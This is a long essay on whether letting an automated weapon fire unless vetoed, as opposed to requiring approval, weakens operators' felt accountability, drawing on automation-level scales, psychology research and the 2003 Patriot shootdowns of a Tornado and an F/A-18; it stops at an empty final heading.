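# Approving or vetoing machine decisions to fire: levels of automation, management by exception and the operator's sense of accountability

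## The claim that a veto weakens accountability

In many modern weapons, a computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and proposes targets, while a human operator keeps some power over whether the weapon fires. Designers can require the operator to approve each decision to fire, or they can let the weapon fire unless the operator vetoes it. According to an argument that builds on the work of the engineer Mary Cummings, this choice affects speed and accuracy and may also affect how accountable the operator feels for what the weapon does.

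Suppose a computer has classed a radar track as an incoming missile and proposes to fire. Under an approval rule, the interceptor launches only if the operator presses a key. Under a veto rule, a countdown starts, and the interceptor launches at zero unless the operator presses a key to stop it. With the same operator, track and weapon, doing nothing therefore results in a shot under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

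Researchers who study automation call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". The default is what happens if the person does nothing. The veto window is the time between when the machine announces an action and when it carries it out, during which a person can still stop it.

People use the word "accountability" for several things. *Check the box!*, a study of software that screens job applicants, defines it as a person's obligation to explain and justify a decision, and separates it from responsibility, the duty to get a task done. Felt accountability is the operator's own sense of having to answer for an outcome. It is distinct from legal liability, since a court may convict an officer who feels no guilt, and from blame by others, since an operator may feel accountable for a death that nobody else blames them for. The claim that a veto weakens accountability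 was originally about felt accountability.

### Cummings's moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) wrote for designers of decision support systems, software that gathers information and recommends a course of action. She argued that an interface to any system that can hurt people may become a "moral buffer", which lets users distance themselves morally from the harm they help to cause. The phrase had already appeared in the title of *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), an article about weapons so autonomous that they need a person only when the goal changes.

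Cummings begins her argument with people's perception that the automation is in charge. She relies here on Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation. In 1983 Sheridan and two co-authors warned that people using such a system "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and so disclaim accountability for its errors. In 1996 he worried about people "blissfully trusting the technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions". Cummings notes that the second passage is one of the few places where the technical literature connects automation with moral responsibility. As she quotes them, both passages are an experienced engineer's warnings, not experimental results.

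Users then come to treat the computer as a legitimate authority. Cummings's main example is APACHE, a statistical tool used in hospitals to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it for consultation only. But the tool is usually right and the staff are overworked, so they may start to follow its output as a rule of thumb. A doctor can then say that the computer decided to withdraw life support.

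Cummings then moves from authority to agency. Pilots ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers, as if a colleague were flying the aircraft. She cites work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who traced this impression to systems that act without human intervention and give little feedback. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science undergraduates, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She reasons that if people credit the machine with agency, they may credit themselves with less, and accountability shifts to the machine. The interviews give little support for that last step, because blaming a computer for its own mistake doesn't show how someone would feel about firing a missile on a computer's advice.

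In her account, distance strengthens the effect. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her figures, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, and 35 per cent refused when they could not. Someone who launches a missile from a thousand miles away is much farther from the victims than Milgram's volunteers were.

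Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend self-censure so that they can do something reprehensible. Disengagement takes place in a person's mind, whereas a moral buffer is an artefact or process outside the person, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that adds ambiguity about who did what. She calls buffers possible conduits for disengagement. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can redesign a buffer but not a person's conscience. Her argument also applies to vetoes, because a rule that the weapon fires unless somebody objects is a process of this kind.

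However, she does not make the comparison herself. She concludes that systems with higher levels of automation "can possibly allow" users to see the computer as an authority and shift accountability to it, and she uses similar conditionals throughout the article. She mentions management by exception once, when describing the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. There she criticises confusing displays and poor training. She reports no test comparing a veto with an approval, and no measurement of what any weapon operator felt.

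Cummings's best-developed example, APACHE, is a case of approval rather than veto, because nothing is switched off unless a doctor acts on the system's output. Cummings thinks it can still act as a buffer. If she is right, a person can approve a decision and still feel that the machine made it. Her article leaves open whether a veto would strengthen this effect.

### What felt accountability does to errors

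There is better evidence on the related question of how operators' judgement changes when they feel little accountability. This evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told this group that the aid sometimes erred but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students obeyed it an average of 3.92 times. Those who afterwards agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load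 responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and because the questionnaire came at the end of the session, some students may have agreed in order to excuse mistakes they already knew about.

In a 2000 flight simulation experiment, which Cummings summarises, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick manipulated accountability directly by requiring participants to justify their strategies and results. Participants under this pressure missed fewer events, followed fewer false instructions and performed better overall.

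Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who felt accountable performed better. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that both students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The pilot data do not prove that feeling accountable causes the checking, because conscientious people may be more likely to do both.

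These experiments all test how accountability affects error. The claim about vetoes is that the firing rule affects accountability, and none of the experiments varied that rule. They do give a reason to care about the operator's sense of accountability, because if a veto weakened it, operators might examine the next track less carefully.

Automation bias also looks different under each rule. Suppose the computer mistakes an airliner for a missile. Under approval, an operator who trusts the computer too much has to press a key before it fires. Under a veto, the same operator does nothing and the computer fires. An observer couldn't tell whether the operator was asleep, had agreed after careful thought, or had trusted the computer too much.

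### Why letting a shot happen may feel different from ordering it

The most direct reason to expect a veto to add to the buffer is that failing to object is an omission. People tend to judge allowing harm as less wrong and less blameworthy than actively causing the same harm, a tendency called omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, put the overall difference at a little under half a standard deviation (g = 0.45, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The interval runs from a negligible effect to a large one. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, though the effect survived most of the corrections.

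Much of that literature concerns how people judge somebody else in a story, not how operators feel about their own omissions. The closest evidence on that feeling comes from an experiment with a virtual pinball machine. In *Something from nothing*, Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. On every trial, the machine showed which way the ball would go if participants did nothing, and pressing a key sent it the other way. On some trials participants chose freely whether to press, and on others they followed a coloured signal. Afterwards they rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they felt they had caused the ball's movement.

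| What the participant did | Mean rating of having caused the movement |
|---|---|
| Chose to press the key | 76.5 |
| Chose to let the default stand | 57.7 |
| Pressed the key on instruction | 46.8 |
| Let the default stand on instruction | 17.9 |

Participants felt about 19 points less like the cause of the outcome when they chose to let the default stand than when they chose to act. Ratings of responsibility followed the same pattern. A second experiment used an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary act and its effect. Tones that followed a keypress seemed to come 73 milliseconds earlier than tones the participants could not control, and tones that followed a decision not to press seemed to come 23 milliseconds earlier. So people do feel agency over omissions, but less than over actions. Applying results about a ball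 to a missile is a large extrapolation, and the experimenters deliberately chose a morally neutral task. They expected the sense of agency for omissions to be more pronounced where the decision carries moral weight.

Omissions are also attractive because they protect people from blame. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, built a game that resembles a veto window. One player had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents from another player's dollar. If the timer ran out, a computer program took the whole dollar, paid the first player 85 cents and left the second with nothing. Letting the timer run out was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents. Even so, 28 per cent of takers did so, and the share rose to 51 per cent when a bystander could dock their pay. Takers were right to expect leniency, as bystanders rated letting the timer expire as less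 wrong than actively taking money (4.3 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale) and punished it less. Victims saw no significant difference between the two.

The game suggests that a weapon operator who expects an inquiry can seek shelter from blame by letting the clock run out, which under a veto means a launch. But the game measured what people chose and how others judged them, not how accountable they felt. A person who lets a timer run out to avoid blame can still feel fully accountable, and may do it because they feel that way.

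The omission argument has a less familiar implication for wrongly holding fire. An operator who fails to stop a real missile has omitted to act under approval, but under a veto has acted by blocking the launch. If people feel less accountable for omissions, a change from approval to veto should make operators feel less accountable for wrongful shots and more accountable for wrongful restraint. The argument doesn't establish whether their total sense of accountability would fall.

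A veto may also make it look as if the machine fired the shot, because the last event before the launch is the end of a countdown rather than the human keypress that approval requires. The systems that Sarter and Woods found easy to mistake for independent agents had the authority to act alone and gave the operator little feedback. An automatic launcher with a veto has that authority, but it need not lack feedback, since a designer could give the supervisor a full account of what the launcher is about to do and why.

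A veto may also weaken accountability by leaving the operator little time to think. Cummings feared that commanders able to redirect a missile in flight would skip the careful deliberation that went into the months of planning older weapons required. A short veto window seems an extreme case of this. In the pinball results, participants felt a sense of agency over leaving the default alone when they had freely chosen to do so. When they had no choice, their ratings did not differ reliably from those for a ball they could neither control nor foresee. An operator who has ten seconds and no means of checking the track is arguably closer to the second condition. But the veto is not always the cause of the hurry. If an incoming missile is twenty seconds away, operators have at most twenty seconds to decide, whether they must approve the shot or can only veto it.

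Finally, responsibility spreads when people share a task. Psychologists call the resulting drop in individual effort social loafing, and Cummings suggested that the computer becomes another member of the group, to which the others can shift responsibility. She proposed involving as few people as possible in a decision, but the evidence for that remedy is weak. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flying task and found that a second crew member changed neither the number of missed events nor the number of false instructions obeyed. These error counts don't show how responsible anyone felt. An operator who approves a computer's proposal also shares the decision with the computer, so this mechanism would distinguish the two rules only if people felt that a veto left them a smaller share than approval does.

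### The last person able to stop the shot

One can also argue that supervisors with a veto should feel more responsible. The weapon will fire unless the supervisor stops it, so every launch is one that the supervisor could have prevented and did not. The supervisor also cannot dismiss a launch as a routine keypress, because firing requires none. On this view, a veto concentrates responsibility in one person, much as a lifeguard on an empty beach has more reason to feel responsible for a drowning than one bather among hundreds.

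Research on social roles gives the argument some support. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) asked people to judge harmful acts and equivalent omissions by characters with different relationships to the victim. People judged acts more harshly than omissions overall, but the gap was wider when the role carried little responsibility. When the role carried more, they paid more attention to the outcome. A person whose whole job is to watch a weapon and stop it when it errs has a great deal of responsibility, so people may judge that person's omissions less leniently than usual. Similarly, the law in France, Germany and Spain makes it a crime for ordinary citizens to withhold help from a person in danger. However, Haidt and Baron measured judgements of others, and the statutes concern liability, so neither shows how accountable an operator feels.

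The pinball ratings bear on the feeling itself, and they fully support neither side of the dispute. Participants who freely let the default stand gave a rating of 57.7, and those who pressed the key because a signal told them to gave 46.8, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Weller and colleagues found that both freedom to choose and pressing the key mattered. An operator who approves forty proposals in a shift because doctrine requires it may feel no more agency than a supervisor who considers one countdown and decides to let it run. If the finding carries over to weapons, what matters is whether the person has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, which either rule can allow or prevent.

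### Three questions for every case

Arguments like these will not settle whether a veto weakens accountability. The cases and experiments people cite for the claim vary greatly in how relevant they are to it, and they can be sorted by asking three questions.

Testing whether a veto weakens accountability requires comparing it with approval. An accident under a veto shows that operators sometimes fail to stop a wrongful shot, but it doesn't show that the same crew would have refused to approve it.

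Studies of this claim may measure different things. An operator's report of feeling responsible is evidence about felt accountability, reaction times and error counts are evidence about behaviour, and an onlooker's verdict is evidence about blame. A veto could lower one of these and raise another. For example, a supervisor could feel detached from a death even though the public blames them entirely for it.

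Systems that fire unless stopped may also be faster than systems that wait for approval, give their operators less to do, and come with different displays and training. Suppose an experimenter compares an unhurried approval with a ten-second veto, and the veto group reports feeling less responsible. The cause could be the default or the time limit. To tell which, the experimenter would have to give both groups the same ten seconds.

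## The ten-level automation scale and its versions for weapons

Researchers usually place approval and veto on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised for underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Divers were reaching depths at which this work became too dangerous, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A teleoperator, a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, could go in their place, but it was hard to steer by hand through murky water with a delayed signal. Engineers did not yet know how to build a robot that could do the job alone, so they looked for parts that a computer could take over.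 At Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory, an operator could teach a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt, run the routine later by pressing a button, and pull on the control stick to take over if something went wrong.

The scale ranks ways of dividing such a job between person and computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in the form researchers now commonly cite. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the scale, gives the default at each level.

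| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | The computer acts |
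| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, then tells the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, then tells the person only if it calculates that it should | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

### The step from approval to veto

The default outcome if the operator does nothing changes only once, between level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto). At both levels the computer has selected one action and has the means to carry it out.

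The step from level 5 to level 6 also adds a deadline, which became tighter as the wording evolved. In the 1978 version, the computer announced its choice in plenty of time for the person to stop it. In Sheridan's 1992 version, the person gets only "a restricted time to veto". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduced this later version for air-defence commanders and designers. Still, a veto does not have to be hurried. A planned strike that goes ahead tomorrow unless a general cancels it is at level 6, and so is a launcher with a ten-second countdown.

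Decisions below level 6 can be just as rushed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, puts the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4, because it tells pilots to climb or descend but cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, half the time Patriot crews had to veto a shot. Time pressure can therefore vary separately from what happens if the operator does nothing, although the wording of levels 5 and 6 links the two.

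If the supervisor has no time to veto, level 6 becomes level 7. The supervisor of a level 7 weapon cannot prevent the first shot, but may be able to switch the weapon off before the next one. The difference is easy to miss in practice because, under US policy on operator-supervised weapons, an operator should be able to halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which may be after the weapon has started firing.

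Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. This difference affects accountability in the sense of an obligation to explain, because an officer who never hears about a shot can't explain it and can hardly feel answerable for it. Two weapons with the same default could therefore leave their supervisors feeling very different degrees of accountability for what the weapons did.

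### Four stages of a decision to fire

A single level of automation describes most machines poorly, because a machine may do one part of a task alone and leave another part to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

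Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire late in the take-off run. The sensors detect the fire at once, but the bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The pilots still make every decision about the fire, but the designers have chosen when the bell alerts them.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, extended Sheridan's work on supervising machines from the seabed to networked military forces, and identified ten problems for the people who supervise their automated systems. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, shows how the four stages apply to a weapon. Its radar finds and tracks objects and its software classifies them, so information acquisition and analysis are both highly automated. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise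 each engagement, which puts the decision at about level 5. The launch and guidance of the missile are then highly automated. Automatic mode moves the decision to level 6 and leaves the other stages unchanged.

Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot crews in both Gulf wars shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in automatic mode, with an operator monitoring. They attribute the system's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified radar tracks, a failure of analysis. An operator who approves a shot at a friendly jet that the software has labelled a missile relies on the same wrong label as one who fails to veto it. If operators feel that the machine made the decision, the reason may be that the software identified the target for them, which it does whether they have to approve the shot or can only veto it.

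Much the same distinction appears in policy debates. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) considers a weapon that uses machine learning to detect and identify a target and then leaves a person to decide whether to engage. Puscas does not count such a weapon as autonomous, but describes it as having functions with varying degrees of autonomy. Calling it a weapon with a human in the loop would describe the decision accurately but leave out how much of the earlier work the machine had done.

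Patriot's two modes also make it harder to say when the human decides to fire. Sheridan distinguished sharing control, in which person and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading control, in which one hands the task over to the other. Hawley and colleagues count an operator's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a trade. Whoever orders the switch has in effect approved a class of shots in advance. If a commander orders it, the commander may feel more accountable for a wrongful launch than the operator who had ten seconds to stop it. Level 6 describes the arrangement at the moment of firing but not the earlier order.

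### Consent and exception in the cockpit

The terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" came to this field from aviation through the work of Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon at the US space agency NASA. Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) when airliners were starting to do more without their pilots' approval. Two people now flew aircraft that had once needed a crew of three, and the new McDonnell Douglas MD-11 reconfigured its own subsystems after certain hardware failures. Ground-proximity warning systems, by contrast, could only alert pilots, who had to avoid the danger themselves.

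Billings described a continuum from a pilot flying by hand to automation that operates by itself. Management by consent and management by exception lie between those ends, and later researchers matched them to levels 5 and 6.

The name "management by exception" is a little misleading for weapons. Business managers had long used it to mean looking only at results that depart from the plan, which their staff point out to them. The supervisor of an automatic launcher may have nobody to point out exceptions, and would then have to examine every shot to find the one that should not happen.

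Billings also listed accountability among the attributes that aircraft automation should have. He meant that the machine should be accountable to the pilot: it should report what it was doing and be able to explain it. This is almost the reverse of the operator's felt accountability, but the two may be connected, because operators who can get an explanation are better able to treat a decision as their own.

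Dekker, who had been Billings's research assistant, recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* how Billings reacted to a plan that would have let aircraft choose their own routes. Air traffic controllers could no longer have spotted every potential collision themselves and would have had to rely on automation, but they would still have taken the blame for an accident. Billings thought it wrong to hold people responsible for anything over which they lacked full authority. He also required that controllers be actively involved, know what was going on and be able to monitor the automation.

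A supervisor with a veto could meet most of these conditions, given enough time and a good display. Active involvement is harder to achieve, because the supervisor normally does nothing. Billings's principle covers when it is fair to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't predict how a veto affects the operator's own sense of accountability.

### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, reduces the ten levels to five. Sharkey, a computer scientist, chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. He judged each level by whether it lets a person deliberate about the target.

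| Sharkey's level | Arrangement | Closest levels on the older scale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects one target and a person must approve it | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects one target and a person has limited time to veto it | 6 | Unacceptable |
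| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

He draws his reasons from the psychology of fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think fast, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions and don't consider what evidence is missing. For example, someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without looking around and seeing that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Slow thinking can correct such mistakes, but stress and pressure to decide quickly disrupt it.

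Sharkey rejects the approval of a single target because of automation bias. He cites Cummings's experiment with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who worked by approving them became significantly less accurate.

He rejects the veto because the short time allowed for it reinforces the same bias. His example is the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, which he dates to 2004, though they happened in 2003. He also argues that a veto conflicts with the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one, but under a veto, an operator who can't decide lets the attack go ahead.

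Sharkey draws the moral line between choosing from several targets and approving the only one a machine suggests. If he is right, it is a mistake to draw that line between approval and veto. Approving a single suggestion would be unacceptable for much the same reason as having only a veto, since the operator is unlikely in either case to look for evidence that the machine is mistaken. This agrees with Cummings's APACHE example, in which doctors could shift responsibility onto a computer that did nothing without them.

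But his line may not be in the right place either. He concedes that people may accept the first target on a ranked list, and he allows lists only where operators have enough time and attention to deliberate. He doesn't explain why the same time and attention could not make it acceptable to approve a single target. An officer with an hour, a live video feed and one proposed target seems better able to deliberate than an officer with ten seconds and a list of five.

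Only his legal argument depends on the default itself. The others depend on haste and excessive trust, which can occur under either rule. The legal argument concerns who is at risk when an operator is unsure, so it is a good reason to prefer approval even if a veto has no effect on how operators feel.

Sharkey also requires any acceptable weapon to have a way to suspend or abort an attack rapidly. He wants this power of veto in addition to a human decision to attack. A missile that needs permission to launch can also have an abort button, although the ten-level scale makes approval and veto look like alternatives. An operator who can still call off a shot after approving it has two chances to prevent a mistake, and might feel more accountable than an operator who has only one.

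### Criticism of the scales

Some critics want engineers to stop using levels altogether. The US Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board objected that levels draw attention to the machine, when every such system combines people and machines. It wanted designers to specify which functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank in the chain of command. For Patriot, that would include the responsibilities of the commander who orders the switch to automatic mode.

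Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues attacked the idea of levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that the word "autonomy" conflates two properties, a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom from outside control. A weapon can have much of one and little of the other. A launcher that fires unless stopped has more freedom than one that waits for approval, even if its software confuses airliners with missiles far more often. Moving from level 5 to level 6 increases the machine's freedom without improving its ability, so a supervisor can't tell from the level whether it is sensible to let the countdown run.

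A single scale from human to machine also suggests that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejected this and proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, with the aim of designing systems that are high in both. An air-defence display that tracked a hundred objects and showed the evidence for each classification might be an example. Its operator would have more automation than a gunner with binoculars, and probably more control over what was shot down.

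Another objection, an empirical one, is that models of levels and stages may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the engineer David Kaber on this point in a reply to him. They wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life, and urged researchers to move away from constrained, artificial situations. If levels do not reliably predict even what operators do, they are a weak basis for predicting how a missile crew will feel.

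Sheridan replies that the critics ask too much of the scale. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular belief that a system is either automated or not, and that they never meant to tell designers which level to choose. He also accepts that a set of levels can take many forms. Other researchers have used the idea in this spirit. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports experiments on intermediate levels, which researchers hoped would keep operators involved and aware of the situation.

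This is a reasonable defence. If the only categories were "manual" and "automatic", nobody could ask whether a veto affects people differently from an approval. But it also limits what the scale can contribute to the moral argument. The numbers only rank the levels, so nobody can infer from them that the step from 5 to 6 matters more than the step from 4 to 5, or that a person at level 6 is one unit less responsible than a person at level 5. The scale records who acts by default and what the person finds out. It does not measure responsibility, felt or otherwise, so researchers who use its levels in experiments have to measure that separately.

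Inagaki imagines an operator left with the tasks that designers could not automate, who asks, "Am I supposed to be responsible for this function, or is the automation?" The operator could learn from the weapon's level of automation what will happen if nobody touches the controls, but not who is responsible.

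## Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Cummings and Sharkey both use Patriot as an example of a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. British investigators concluded that a crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado and had about a minute to decide. The missile that hit the F/A-18 launched automatically after an officer gave an order without realising it would cause a launch. These fuller accounts differ from the usual one, in which the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision and failed to do so.

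### How a Patriot crew fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and a tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Voice and data links normally connect the battery to a battalion headquarters, which has a wider picture of the airspace.

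The software classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers a coded radio query from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically, so a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, even though a broken transponder could be the cause. The crew then sees a symbol for the kind of object the software has identified, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself.

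*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that what happens next depends on the mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Semi-automatic mode requires the crew's approval, while automatic mode gives them a veto. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators can influence the software's reasoning during an engagement.

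One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to tell apart. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

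In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to manage each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and he thinks the Army left the war with unwarranted trust in the mode.

In 2003 Patriot was again assigned to stop ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, and a crew fired at the Tornado under this rule.

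### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. Its pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

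The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The track met all the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew launched.

The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield was enough to meet them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. Ground staff had checked its encrypted channel before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted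 channel, but the battery didn't have the codes for it loaded, and the Board concluded that this made the accident more likely.

The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a better picture of the airspace.

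The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

The effect of delay depended on the battery's default. If the battery needed the crew's authorisation to fire, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if it was going to fire by itself, waiting could have led to the aircraft's destruction. An approval rule protects against a wrong classification when unsure operators wait, but this crew's training discouraged waiting.

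The Board did not name the firing mode, but its wording suggests that the crew decided to fire: they "launched the missile" and might have "delayed firing". US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the crew fired believing they were defending themselves, and that they followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

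The news site Breaking Defense reports instead that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down. The Defense Science Board task force gives this some support by calling Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". But that description covers the whole war, and nearly all of Patriot's engagements were against ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that at the time of the second shootdown the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". If crews could set automatic mode for ballistic missiles alone, a battery might have fired by itself at a ballistic missile but still needed authorisation to fire at an anti-radiation missile. This would reconcile the accounts, but none of them confirms it.

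The word "autonomous" may have added to the confusion. The Board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for a firing mode.

A Patriot crew probably chose to fire at the Tornado. The British investigators had statements from US witnesses and shared information with the Army's own investigators, whereas Breaking Defense gave no source for what it said about the mode. If the British account is right, one of the best-known examples of a failed veto was really a mistaken approval. In Cummings's other military example, the USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a person also approved firing.

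### The F/A-18

Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode and follow tracks, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under the pressure of the moment.

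The launcher fired a PAC-3, a new type of missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. According to the Arms Control Association, PAC-3s shot down two of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot destroyed. A PAC-3 switches to its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but a Navy F/A-18 was in the area, and the PAC-3 hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

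The accounts differ about what the software got wrong. The Defense Science Board task force wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's version, the track corresponded to no real object and the aircraft was in the wrong place. If he is right, a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have prevented the launch, because the battery was not firing at the aircraft's track. Hawley is the main public source for the sequence of orders. He had argued against relying on automatic mode since before the war, so he had a stake in how people interpreted the accident.

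On his account, the case does not fit the usual picture of a veto either, because while the launchers were on standby, no missile would launch unless an officer acted. That resembles an approval rule, but the officer who acted thought he was approving preparations, with the decision to fire still to come. Commanders had made the default safer, but a single order was enough to take the batteries from being unable to fire to firing by themselves.

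Hawley does not say how much time passed between the order and the launch, and he describes no countdown that anyone could have stopped. Army investigators later focused on the time after the launch, when an operator could still have aborted the missile.

### The ten-second veto

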